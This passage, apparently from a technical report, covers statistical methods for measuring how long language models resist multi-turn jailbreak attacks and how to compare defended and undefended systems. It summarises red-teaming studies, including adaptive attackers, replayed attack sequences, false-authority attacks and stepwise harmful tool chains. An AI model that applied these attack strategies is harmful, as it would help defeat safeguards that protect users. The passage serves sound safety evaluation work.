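The area under the curve uses the judge's full scale, and a tester can calculate it without choosing a threshold for compromise. But a run with nine perfect replies and one total failure averages 0.90, while a run with ten replies at 0.85 averages 0.85. If the failure was a complete set of instructions for something dangerous and the 0.85s were slightly careless refusals, the average ranks the more dangerous run as safer.

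The average also does not depend on the order of the scores. The run would score 0.90 whether the total failure came at turn 1 or turn 10, although T would be 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. A safeguard that delayed every failure by nine turns would not change the graded area. This is a more basic problem for measuring time to compromise than the hidden failure.

Novikova and colleagues used their own logs, in which a judge had scored the risk of each reply from 0 to 100, to test whether a middling score is a sign that the system will later be broken. On HarmBench, once a reply scored above 20, the attack was two to five times as likely to succeed at a later turn, but higher scores added little. Runs whose best score had reached 80 or more without a success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs that had peaked between 40 and 60.

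This is partly an artefact of the attacker. R³ withdraws a message unless the reply beats the best score so far, and a run that has already scored 90 has little room to improve, so it wastes its retries. The same judge produced the risk score and the verdict of success, and it once declared a success at a risk of 35. Even so, nothing in the logs supports averaging the scores as if a reply at 60 were twice as close to a compromise as one at 30.

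### Turns after a compromise

A graded average needs a score for every turn, including those after the system has first failed. Suppose a run scores 1 at turn 1 and 0 at turn 2. If the tester stops scoring there, the average is 0.5. If the tester carries the failure forward to turn 10, the average is 0.1. If the conversation continues and the system refuses eight more times, the average is 0.9.

The rule can change the apparent benefit of a safeguard as well. Give every reply in the running example a 1 if it was safe and a 0 if it was the compromise, and suppose that when a conversation continues, all later replies are safe:

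| Rule after a compromise | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop scoring | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Carry the failure forward | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Continue the conversation | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

(The top row's difference is 0.14 before rounding.)

The safeguard adds 34 points to the score under one rule and five under another, though the compromises are the same. When a run stops at a compromise, its score is divided by the number of turns it lasted, so a failure at turn 2 halves the score but a failure at turn 10 lowers it by only a tenth. If the tester pools all the turns instead of averaging run by run, the scores become 0.83 and 0.96, because the long, safe runs carry more weight.

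When scores are all-or-nothing, carrying a failure forward to every later turn makes the graded area a measure of time to failure. A run that breaks at turn k scores 1 on the first k − 1 turns and 0 from turn k on, so the average over all runs is (S(1) + ... + S(H)) / H. This equals 1 minus the rectangle area, so the 0.39 and 0.73 in the table are 1 − 0.61 and 1 − 0.27. Carrying the failure forward is right if the attacker keeps what the system gave away, as with written instructions.

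A tester can extend the area under the curve to graded scores by replacing each turn's score with the lowest so far. A ten-turn run that scores 1 on every turn except for a single 0 then averages 0 if the failure comes at turn 1 and 0.9 if it comes at turn 10, so the average depends on when the failure happens. But one mistakenly low score at turn 1 would also cap the score of every later turn, so this version is much more sensitive to judging errors than an ordinary average.

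Continuing the conversation is the right choice for measuring recovery, but the result depends on what the attacker does next. An attacker that has what it wanted may ask harmless follow-up questions, and safe answers to them will raise the system's score. In the example above, the eight refusals raise the average from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the attacker keeps what it obtained. To measure recovery, testers should therefore decide in advance how the attacker will behave after a success and use the same behaviour in both arms.

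### The worst turn

The simplest way to stop good turns from hiding a bad one is to report the lowest score in each run, or the share of runs with any failure. Hu and colleagues report both alongside an average. They trained two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to stay safe in conversation, then tested them on dialogues of up to ten turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3. A dialogue passes their main test if its average score is at least 2.8.

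| Measure | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of at least 2.8 | 12.6% | 55.6% | 24.7% | 64.9% |
| Any unsafe reply | 82.1% | 32.2% | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Failure at the final turn | 55.7% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 3.4% |
| Mean of the worst scores | −1.23 | 1.31 | −0.62 | 1.54 |
| Survival through turn 8 | 6.0% | 67.7% | 12.9% | 71.2% |

Every measure improves a lot, so any of them supports the conclusion that the training helped, but the size of the remaining problem depends on which measure is used. After training, the 3B model fails at the final turn in under 3% of dialogues but gives an unsafe reply somewhere in 32%. In nearly 30% of dialogues, it seems to have given an unsafe reply earlier but ended safely.

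The threshold of 2.8 is strict enough that a single terrible reply fails a dialogue, because ten replies can lose only two points in total and one reply at −3 loses six. But nine replies at 3 and one at 1 average exactly 2.8 and pass. The same dialogue counts as broken in the survival analysis, where any score below 2 is a failure. Ten replies at 2 fail the average but survive all ten turns.

The judge is instructed to give negative scores only to harmful replies and a 0 or 1 to bare refusals, so the survival curves count bare refusals as safety failures. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. When only negative scores counted as failures, estimated survival through turn 10 was 9% for the base model and 80% for the trained one. That is a gap of 71 points, compared with 67 under the original threshold, so bare refusals don't explain the difference between the models.

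About 18% of the base 3B model's dialogues contain no unsafe reply, yet its estimated survival through turn 8 is only 6%. The dialogues average 6.3 turns, and many end before turn 8. Kaplan-Meier treats those that end early without an unsafe reply as censored rather than as survivors. The two measures may also define an unsafe reply differently.

A worst-turn score has the opposite weakness to an average, because it treats one lapse the same as ten. During training, Hu and colleagues combine the two, with a reward equal to

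$$\lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for turn t, on a scale from 0 to 1 that includes usefulness and faithfulness as well as safety, and $\bar r$ is its average. With λ at 0.5, the run with nine perfect turns and one total failure gets 0.45 and the run with ten turns at 0.85 gets 0.85, which puts them in the right order. When Hu and colleagues left this reward out, the 3B model's pass rate fell from 55.5% to 51.1%. As a published measure the combination would be hard to interpret, since a score of 0.45 could come from many different runs, and it still ignores when the failure happened.

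### From turns to conversations

Any-failure rates rise with the number of turns even if the system never gets weaker, so they are hard to compare with single-turn results. With TIS, one of the older training methods that Hu and colleagues tested, the 3B model has a pass rate of 73% on single prompts and 27% on dialogues, and they describe this kind of drop as a collapse. But if turns were independent, a model with a 73% chance of a perfect reply at each turn would give six perfect replies in a row only 15% of the time. The dialogue test is slightly more lenient than requiring six perfect replies, and it uses different prompts, but a fall from 73% to 27% doesn't by itself show that long conversations weaken the model.

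Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give an inequality that connects the two levels without assuming independence. They add up the probability of an unsafe reply at each turn:

$$R_H = \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(\text{reply } t \text{ is unsafe})$$

This sum is the average number of unsafe replies per conversation. If an attack succeeds when at least one reply is unsafe, then

$$\text{ASR}_H \le \min(1, R_H)$$

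This is because a conversation with any unsafe replies counts once towards the ASR and at least once towards the sum. The two sides are equal when no conversation has more than one unsafe reply. In the undefended example, eight of ten runs broke, so if the system recovered after one unsafe reply each time, both sides would be 0.8. If it kept complying after every break, the share of unsafe replies at turn t would be F(t), and the sum would be 6.1, the same as RMJD. The inequality would then put no useful limit on the ASR, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

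The sum also gives a lower limit on the ASR. No conversation can have more than H unsafe replies, so the ASR is at least $R_H/H$. With all-or-nothing scores and ten turns, an average safety of 0.90 means an average of one unsafe reply per conversation. The ASR could then be as low as 10%, if one conversation in ten is unsafe at every turn, or as high as 100%, if every conversation has one unsafe reply.

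Li and colleagues use the inequality to argue that training on single prompts can make whole conversations safer. They also prove that low training loss doesn't guarantee this, because two models can have the same loss while one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does. Their experiments count an attack as successful if any turn succeeds. Over five models and seven multi-turn attacks, their method had a mean ASR of 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best competing method for each model.

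An ASR of 29% means an average of at least 0.29 unsafe replies per conversation, but the true average could be several times that. A tester who records both the average and the ASR can divide the first by the second to get the average number of unsafe replies in a compromised conversation. For the undefended example, that is 1 if the system recovers at once and 7.6 if it never recovers.

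## Normalising the scores

In the running example, the areas under the survival curves are 4.7 turns without the safeguard and 7.6 turns with it, out of a possible ten. To compare such areas across tests of different lengths, testers have to divide them by another quantity, such as the horizon, the number of turns played, the length of the attack plan or the undefended result. Each choice introduces its own assumption.

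### What to divide by

Dividing by the horizon gives 0.47 and 0.76. A system that never breaks scores 1, and one that always breaks on the first turn scores 0.10 in a ten-turn test and 0.20 in a five-turn test, because T includes the turn of the compromise. The division assumes that surviving half of a test means the same whatever its length, which is rarely true. A system with a constant hazard of 30% per turn scores 0.55 over five turns, 0.32 over ten and 0.07 over fifty, though it is equally easy to break in all three.

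Dividing the number of compromises by the number of turns played gives a rate, the inverse of the earlier constant-hazard estimate of average T. It is 17% without the safeguard and 3.9% with it, a factor of 4.3. The rate treats all turns alike. If the hazard is constant, the expected rate is the same at any horizon, which is a big advantage, but the hazard in the running example isn't constant. Over the first 3 turns, the rates are 5 in 26 and 3 in 27, a factor of only 1.7. If the tester had continued to turn 100 and nothing more had broken, the factor would be 8.3. Medical statisticians use a similar rate, the average hazard. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises choosing its horizon in advance and making sure enough patients are still at risk by then.

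A four-phase attack that completes at most one phase per turn needs at least four turns, so a T of 4 means no resistance and a T of 8 means two turns per phase. Dividing T by the number of phases makes long and short attacks easier to compare, but it assumes that the phases are equally hard and that the safeguard doesn't affect the plan. Suppose the safeguard forces the attacker to replace a three-phase plan with a six-phase one, and T rises from 3 to 6. Both results are one turn per phase, so the normalised score hides the safeguard's benefit. The tester can avoid this by fixing one plan length for each request before running either arm.

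*Helpful to a Fault* reports each defence's effect as a percentage reduction from the undefended score. In English, with up to five strategies, a safety reminder in the instructions cut Qwen3-Next's harm score by 38.9%, from 67.8 to about 41, which is still well above the 28.0 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored without any added defence. OpenAI's moderation service cut Qwen3-Next's score by 12.5% and a prompt classifier from Meta cut it by 3.8%. The reminder also cut Qwen3-Next's score in Urdu by 38.9%, but the agent is equally safe in both languages only if the undefended scores were equal too. McCaw, Kim and Wei (2022), in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*, likewise argue that a relative measure in a cancer trial lacks context unless readers can see how the comparison group fared.

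### Difference, ratio and share of possible improvement

Once both areas are on a scale from 0 to 1, there are three common ways to compare them:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.76 − 0.47 | 0.29 | How much more of the test does the system survive? |
| Ratio | 0.76 / 0.47 | 1.62 | How many times as long does it last within the test? |
| Share of possible improvement | 0.29 / (1 − 0.47) | 0.55 | How much of the time lost does the safeguard recover? |

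The difference of 0.29 equals 2.9 turns per run in a ten-turn test. The share is the proportional fall in time lost, from 5.3 turns to 2.4.

The three measures can disagree badly when the undefended system is already strong:

| Undefended | Defended | Difference | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
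| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −2.50 |

In the third row the safeguard is perfect, but the difference and the ratio make it look weak because there was little left to gain. The share gives it the maximum score. However, the share exaggerates trivial changes in the last two rows, where its denominator is very small. With 100 runs per arm, the gap between 0.98 and 0.99 is ten turns in total, and a single run that breaks at turn 1 loses nine turns. If the undefended system never breaks, the share is undefined.

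Physics teachers have long used the same formula, which they call "normalised gain", to measure how much of what students didn't know at the start of a course they had learnt by the end. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared it with a standard measure of effect size, using the test scores of 4,551 students. They found that normalised gain favours groups with high starting scores. An earlier study they cite found the opposite bias, so dividing by the room for improvement may not make strong and weak systems comparable.

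The choice of measure also affects the rankings in *Helpful to a Fault*. The table shows how much each agent's harm score rose when the attacker went from a single prompt to as many as ten strategies. (Here a higher score is worse, so the last column is the share of possible deterioration.)

| Model | Rise in points | Rise in per cent | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 37.6 | 107% | 58% |
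| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 98% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 102% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.8 | 40% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 | 11% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest harm score under both kinds of attack, yet it has the second-largest percentage rise, mostly because its single-prompt score was only 16.0. That score has a margin of error of 4.8 points either way, and varying it within that range would give a rise of anywhere from 55% to 188%.

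### One safeguard at three horizons

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 per turn without a safeguard and 0.1 with it. The true average times to compromise are 1/0.3 = 3.33 turns and 1/0.1 = 10 turns, a ratio of exactly 3. For a constant hazard *h*, the restricted mean is

$$E[\min(T,H)] = \frac{1-(1-h)^H}{h}$$

The results at three horizons are:

| | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean, undefended | 2.77 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
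| Restricted mean, defended | 4.10 | 6.51 | 9.95 |
| Ratio | 1.48 | 2.01 | 2.98 |
| Difference, divided by H | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Share of possible improvement | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| ASR, undefended | 83% | 97% | almost 100% |
| ASR, defended | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |

The ratio starts low because a short test cuts off more of the defended runs than the undefended ones. With a horizon of one turn, it would be 1 for any safeguard. The ratio of attack success rates instead starts high and falls towards 1 as the test gets longer. At one turn the rates are 30% for undefended runs and 10% for defended ones, which shows the full threefold effect, but by turn 50 nearly every run in both arms has ended in a successful attack.

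With constant hazards these two distortions cancel exactly, so the ratio of restricted means multiplied by the ratio of success rates is always 3. At H = 10, for example, it is 2.01 × 97/65. This works because the success rate divided by the restricted mean is the number of compromises per turn played, which is the hazard. If a tester publishes both numbers for each arm, readers can recover the true ratio, provided the hazards are constant.

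A developer who wanted to present the safeguard favourably could run the fifty-turn test and report that the system lasts three times as long, or run the five-turn test and report that the safeguard recovers 59% of the time lost. A critic could report that the safeguard recovers only 14%, or that it barely changes the success rate. All four statements correctly describe the same safeguard, so a normalised figure can't be interpreted without its horizon.

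The same thing happens with real patients. Royston and Parmar (2014), in *An approach to trial design and analysis*, reanalysed a trial in advanced ovarian cancer. The treatment's advantage in survival shrank from 16 percentage points at two years to 9 at five years, while its advantage in restricted mean survival time grew from 0.20 years to 0.59. Their figures imply that the ratio of the restricted means rose from 1.13 to about 1.25, but the share of possible improvement fell from about 43% to 23%. A reader who saw only one of these pairs could conclude that the benefit was growing or fading, depending on the pair.

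### When the order changes

The horizon can change which of two safeguards looks better, as well as the apparent size of an effect. Suppose safeguard A permanently blocks half of all requests and does nothing about the rest, which succeed at turn 1. Safeguard B gives every request a constant hazard of 10% per turn.

| Horizon | ASR with A | ASR with B | Area with A | Area with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
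| 5 | 50% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 50% | 65% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

At five turns B is better on both measures, and at 20 turns A is. At ten turns A has the better success rate, but B still has the better area because that measure includes the early turns, when B did better. B is therefore the better choice against attackers who give up early, and A against those who persist.

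*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal between two attacks, ADV-LLM and Augmentation. Each was tested through repeated independent attempts at 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but Augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, Augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A developer who tested only single attempts would therefore have prioritised the attack that was less successful over many attempts.

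Feng and colleagues explain the reversal by how the chance of success varies between requests. An attack that works easily on some requests and almost never on others starts well and then stalls. They describe this variation with a beta distribution, and it leads to a simple rule for extending a curve from *n* attempts to a larger number *N*:

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

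If 20% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% will be unbroken after 1,000. A larger α means a faster fall; one passage in the paper says the opposite, but the formula is clear. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler estimate, which assumes that requests with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, was off by 12.0 points. The method is a good way to estimate results beyond the tested number of attempts when those attempts are independent retries, but it can't extend results from a ten-turn conversation to fifty turns.

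*Helpful to a Fault* has a smaller reversal. With ten strategies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's harm score rises by 102% and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 98%, but with five strategies the increases are 75% and 83%. The margins of error are far too wide for either order to mean much. The discovery curves never change order, so dividing by a small baseline is what makes the ranking unstable here.

### Averaging over requests

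When a tester runs the same requests in both arms, averaging the ratios for each request can make a safeguard appear to lengthen the time to compromise even though the total time falls. Suppose the first request breaks at turn 1 undefended and turn 4 defended, and the second breaks at turn 8 undefended and turn 4 defended. The ratios of defended to undefended time are 4 and 0.5, and their mean is 2.25, which suggests that the safeguard more than doubles the time. But the total falls from nine turns to eight, so the ratio of the means is 0.89.

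The two results differ because the mean of ratios counts each request equally, while the ratio of means weights each one by how long the undefended system lasted, so the second request counts eight times as much as the first. The mean of ratios can also make either system appear to last longer, depending on which way the tester divides. Dividing undefended by defended gives ratios of 0.25 and 2, with a mean of 1.125, which suggests that the undefended system lasts longer.

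*Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which the ratios of three imaginary firms average 3,367 in one direction and 0.3367 in the other. The paper recommends the geometric mean, which is consistent in both directions. For the two requests, the geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 0.5, or 1.41. With the ratios inverted, it is 0.71, the inverse of 1.41.

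The choice of average doesn't always matter. *A simulation study to check the accuracy of approximating averages of ratios* (van Zyl, 2013) found no significant difference between the two methods in simulated data on scientific citations. The two methods will also give similar results in a safety test if the safeguard helps about equally on easy and hard requests, but a tester can't know beforehand whether it does.

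Runs that don't break cause more trouble. Suppose again that the three requests whose defended runs broke did so at the same turns in the undefended arm. Their ratios are all 1. For five other requests, only the undefended run broke, so each ratio has only a lower bound. For the last two, neither run broke, and the ratio could be anything. A tester who averages only the three known ratios gets 1, which implies that the safeguard had no effect, even though it stopped five of the eight attacks that succeeded without it.

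Substituting 10 for every unbroken run makes all the ratios calculable and gives an average of 1.93, compared with 1.62 for the ratio of restricted means. But it counts the last two requests as showing no effect, when the test was too short to show one. It is better to run each request many times in each arm and compare the restricted means for that request, which are always finite.

The mix of requests matters too. Imagine a test with 80 requests about misinformation and 20 about weapons:

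| | Undefended | Defended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (80 requests) | 3.0 turns | 6.0 turns | 2.00 |
| Weapons (20 requests) | 8.0 turns | 4.0 turns | 0.50 |
| All requests weighted equally | 4.0 turns | 5.6 turns | 1.40 |
| Both categories weighted equally | 5.5 turns | 5.0 turns | 0.91 |

Whether the safeguard appears to help or harm depends on how the requests are weighted. Weighting them all equally adopts whatever mix the test set's writers chose. Novikova and colleagues found large differences between 12 categories of harm. Their attacker succeeded more easily on violence and self-harm, while on hate it failed against most of the six models. Adding more hate requests to a test like theirs would therefore make most of the models look safer. The tester should publish results by category and, if one category matters much more than the others, set its weight before the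 test.

### Rescaled judge scores

The judges described so far use different scales, including 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and −3 to 3. A tester can convert any score to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range. The converted scales have the same endpoints, but equal differences in score don't necessarily represent equal differences in harm, either between scales or within one.

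On a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores are more harmful, suppose one safeguard lowers a typical reply from 9 to 7 and another lowers it from 4 to 1. The second removes more points, but the first might prevent far more harm if a 9 is a working set of instructions and a 7 lacks a crucial step. If harm doubled with every point, the first would prevent about 27 times as much as the second. Nobody knows how points actually convert to harm, and the conversion probably differs between kinds of request.

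Ratios also depend on where the scale starts. On a scale where a refusal scores 1, a fall in the average from 2 to 1.5 is a 25% reduction. If the tester first subtracts 1 so that a refusal scores 0, the same fall is from 1 to 0.5, a 50% reduction. On a scale with negative scores, percentages can be meaningless.

Novikova and colleagues also found that their risk score only weakly predicted a later success. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on their other set of tasks.

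Thresholds are safer because whether a reply reaches 7 out of 10 doesn't depend on how much worse an 8 is than a 7. Survival curves at two or three thresholds therefore stay the same under any conversion that preserves the order of the scores. The tester still has to justify the thresholds, but readers can at least see what they are.

### The minimum report

A normalised score is useful only alongside the numbers behind it. The tester should publish both raw curves, the absolute values for both arms, the horizon, the clock, and the rule for turns after a compromise. Novikova and colleagues would add the query budget, the choice of judge, and whether the attacker can withdraw messages, since each affects the success rate.

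Results at several horizons are just as important. McCaw and colleagues suggest fixing the main horizon in advance, then repeating the analysis at others. Royston and Parmar recommend plotting the measures against time and reporting them at one to three relevant points. This takes little space in medical papers. *Epidemiology of Status Epilepticus in Kazakhstan*, a study of prolonged epileptic seizures, gives both the difference and the ratio of restricted means at 30 days and at each year from one to five.

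For the running example, the clock counts turns in a single conversation, the horizon is 10, and a run that breaks counts as broken from then on. The results are:

| Up to turn | Broken, undefended | Broken, defended | Restricted mean, undefended | Restricted mean, defended | Ratio | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
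| 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 1.62 | 0.55 |

The share of possible improvement rises with the horizon here, whereas it fell in the constant-hazard example. All the defended runs that broke did so in the first three turns, so the safeguard's advantage kept growing afterwards. No general formula can convert a normalised score from one horizon to another, but a reader who has the curves can calculate the score for any horizon up to the end of the test.

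## Running the defended and undefended tests

A pair of survival curves shows the effect of a safeguard only if the two arms are otherwise identical. A careful tester can hold most conditions constant, but not the attacker's messages, because an attacker that adapts to the replies it gets will soon send the two systems different messages.

### Setting up the two arms

A fair test goes like this:

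1. Before any runs, choose the requests, judge, clock, horizon and stopping rule, and use the same ones in both arms. Leave out any requests that helped to develop the safeguard.
2. Fix the model version, its settings and its instructions. The defended arm has all of these plus the safeguard.
3. Give both arms the same attacker with the same budget.
4. Run each request several times per arm with different random seeds, since the attacker and the system can both answer differently each time.
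5. Shuffle the runs so that the two arms take turns over the same period.
6. Put harmless tasks through both systems, in exactly the configuration that the attacker faced.

Shuffling matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests models in 21 scenarios, including one where the model plays a merchant in a game and mustn't give goods away. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in this scenario five times and never succeeded. In a follow-up study, the same attacker beat the same model in 10 of 15 runs. Neither set of runs had a safeguard. A useless safeguard added to the April runs would have seemed to stop every attack when compared with the later runs. This is the largest shift among the 18 such pairings the two studies share, so it may just be luck. Shuffling the runs would have ruled out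 a change in the model as the cause.

Repetition matters because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Jain and colleagues compared five runs with 60 for nine combinations of scenario and model. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate averaged 57 percentage points wide with five runs and 18 with 60.

The same check should stop a live run and decide its result. In the main test, 13 of the 945 runs were stopped early by an event that didn't meet the final criterion for a compromise. The test recorded 108 compromises, and it could have recorded up to 121 if those runs had continued. Using the final criterion from the start would also have given the attacker the right feedback.

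### Replaying recorded attacks

Testers can keep the attacker's messages the same by replaying them. They record attacks on the undefended system, then send the same messages in the same order to both arms. Any difference beyond chance is then due to the safeguard. Replay takes few resources, and it measures how well the safeguard works against copied attacks, which matters in practice because many attackers reuse published ones.

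The undefended system needs the replay too, as an experiment by Jain and colleagues shows. They took 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each one three times against the model it had beaten. The attacks worked in only 125 of 186 trials, or 67%. Against Claude Opus 4.6, they worked in 44%. A tester who compared the original recordings, all of them successes, with replays against a defended system would credit a useless safeguard with stopping a third of the attacks, or more than half on Opus. (Stricter judging can't explain the drop, because all 62 recordings had met the criterion for success used in the replays.)

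A bigger problem is that the recorded messages were written in reply to a different system. Suppose the undefended system complied at turn 4, and the recorded message at turn 5 thanks it and asks for the next part. If the defended system refuses at turn 4, that message no longer makes sense, whereas a real attacker would respond to the refusal. Replay therefore counts every attack that the safeguard disrupts as a success for the safeguard, including those that could have worked with a reworded message.

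Changing the model has a similar effect. When Jain and colleagues replayed each of the 62 sequences against the two models it had not been recorded on, the sequences worked in 44 of 372 trials, or 12%. The rate varied widely between pairs of models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A safeguard that changes how a system replies can likewise make it an unfamiliar target. A high success rate on replay therefore counts against a safeguard, but a low one is weak evidence that the safeguard would resist an attacker who adapts.

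It is best to run both kinds of test. Suppose a tester makes 100 live attacks on each system and then replays the 80 that succeeded against the undefended one:

| Successful attacks | Undefended | Defended | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 80 recordings | 54 | 12 | 78% |
| 100 live attacks | 80 | 65 | 19% |

This imaginary safeguard stops most copied attacks but does poorly against attackers who adapt to it. A developer might still reasonably ship it if most attackers copy. A developer who saw only the top row would greatly overestimate the safeguard, and one who saw only the bottom row wouldn't know that it stops most copied attacks.

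### Letting the attacker adapt

In a live test, the same attacker faces both arms but sends different messages to each, so the tester can't match the conversations turn by turn. The result also depends on how well the attacker handles this particular safeguard. This makes it harder to explain why the safeguard works, but a developer needs to know how well an attacker can handle the safeguard before relying on it.

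Sheoran and Hao measured how much adaptation adds to an attack by testing GPT-4.1-mini as a medical chatbot in four-turn conversations. They compared three versions of the attack. All three began with the same questions, and the judge found about 35% of the first replies unsafe. A fixed script of follow-up messages raised the unsafe rate to 58.6% by turn 4. An attacker that kept the script's sequence of tactics but reworded each message to fit the previous reply reached only 59.7%. An attacker free to choose its tactics reached 78.8%. A tester who lets the attacker adapt only its wording may therefore miss most of the effect of adaptation.

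The main test in *Adaptive Adversaries* allows up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts each round in a new session without any memory of earlier ones, while the attacker remembers all of them. From the system's side every round is a retry, and only the attacker builds on what came before. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender, and these are the success rates against each of them, averaged over the three attackers:

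| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked almost perfect in a one-round test, partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. Attack success rates were still rising at round 15, so nobody knows where they level off.

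The rise could have come from extra attempts alone, so they ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies to them. With the same 15 attempts, this attacker succeeded in none of 36 runs, while the normal attacker succeeded in 13 of 36. In these scenarios, then, extra attempts barely helped unless the attacker could learn from its failures.

They also tested a safeguard, one added paragraph instructing the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Opus was the live attacker both with and without the safeguard. Over six scenarios and three models, successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 to 70 in 270, but the effect varied widely by scenario. Successes fell from 23 to none in two scenarios where the attacker claims authority it doesn't have, and stayed at 18 in one where the model has to keep a previous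 user's password secret.

The drop is too large to put down to chance, but the test favored the paragraph. One of the paragraph's examples, a case that an original report calls high risk and a later addendum calls "cleared", is very close to one of the six scenarios. A fairer test would use scenarios that don't resemble the paragraph's wording. A third arm with an unrelated paragraph of the same length would show whether the advice mattered or whether any extra text would have had some effect. For the defended and undefended arms, the published tables give only the number of successes within 15 rounds, so they don't show whether the paragraph delayed the 70 attacks that still worked.

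### A gain that faded

Some safeguards mostly delay an attack. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, tested several on agents that use software tools. In each of the 483 cases, every action looks harmless, but the last one completes something harmful. Each run starts by replaying a written history, the same in both arms, in which the agent has already carried out the earlier actions. A live attacker then has three turns to get the agent to carry out the last one.

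The fixed history makes the arms easy to compare, but it gives no credit to a safeguard that would have stopped one of the earlier actions. The clock also starts after the history ends, so turn 1 in the table is the first live turn. The agent runs on GPT-4.1, and the last column is calculated from the success rates:

| Safeguard | ASR by turn 1 | ASR by turn 2 | ASR by turn 3 | Restricted mean (turns) |
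|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 1.20 |
| Reasoning prompt | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 1.61 |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 1.56 |

The reasoning prompt tells the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of an action before taking it. It lowered the attack success rate by 28.8 points at the first live turn, the largest reduction of any safeguard in the study, but by only 6.7 points at the third. ToolShield, which adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks, started with a reduction of 18.9 points and ended with 15.3. The reasoning prompt is still slightly ahead on the restricted mean because of its strong first turn. Three other prompts did little by comparison, with final attack success rates between 87.0% and 93.2%.

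Li and colleagues say the attacker learnt to get round the reasoning prompt. That may be right, but an attacker that had learnt nothing would also have won some of its second and third tries. Separating the two explanations would require a control like the memoryless attacker in *Adaptive Adversaries*. ToolShield also had an advantage because its guidelines came from attacks in the same environments as the test, so it might be less durable in new ones.

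The gain didn't fade on the other three models that the team tested with the reasoning prompt:

| Model | Gain at turn 1 (points) | Gain at turn 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.8 | 7.7 |

These gains are the undefended rates minus the defended rates, which the paper lists separately. For the last three models, there is a sign that the two arms weren't quite alike. The judge also rated whether the attacker's messages looked harmful, and about 0.5% of first live messages did in the undefended runs, compared with about 3% with the reasoning prompt. The attacker writes that message before seeing any live reply, so the safeguard shouldn't have affected it. On GPT-4.1, the two figures were the same. Any tester with a live attacker can easily check for this by comparing the attacker's first messages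 between arms.

These results all come from a single run of each case. Li and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps, such as the one between the two best safeguards at the third turn. But with 483 cases per arm, a fall from 28.8 to 6.7 points is too large to be noise.

### Letting the attacker prepare

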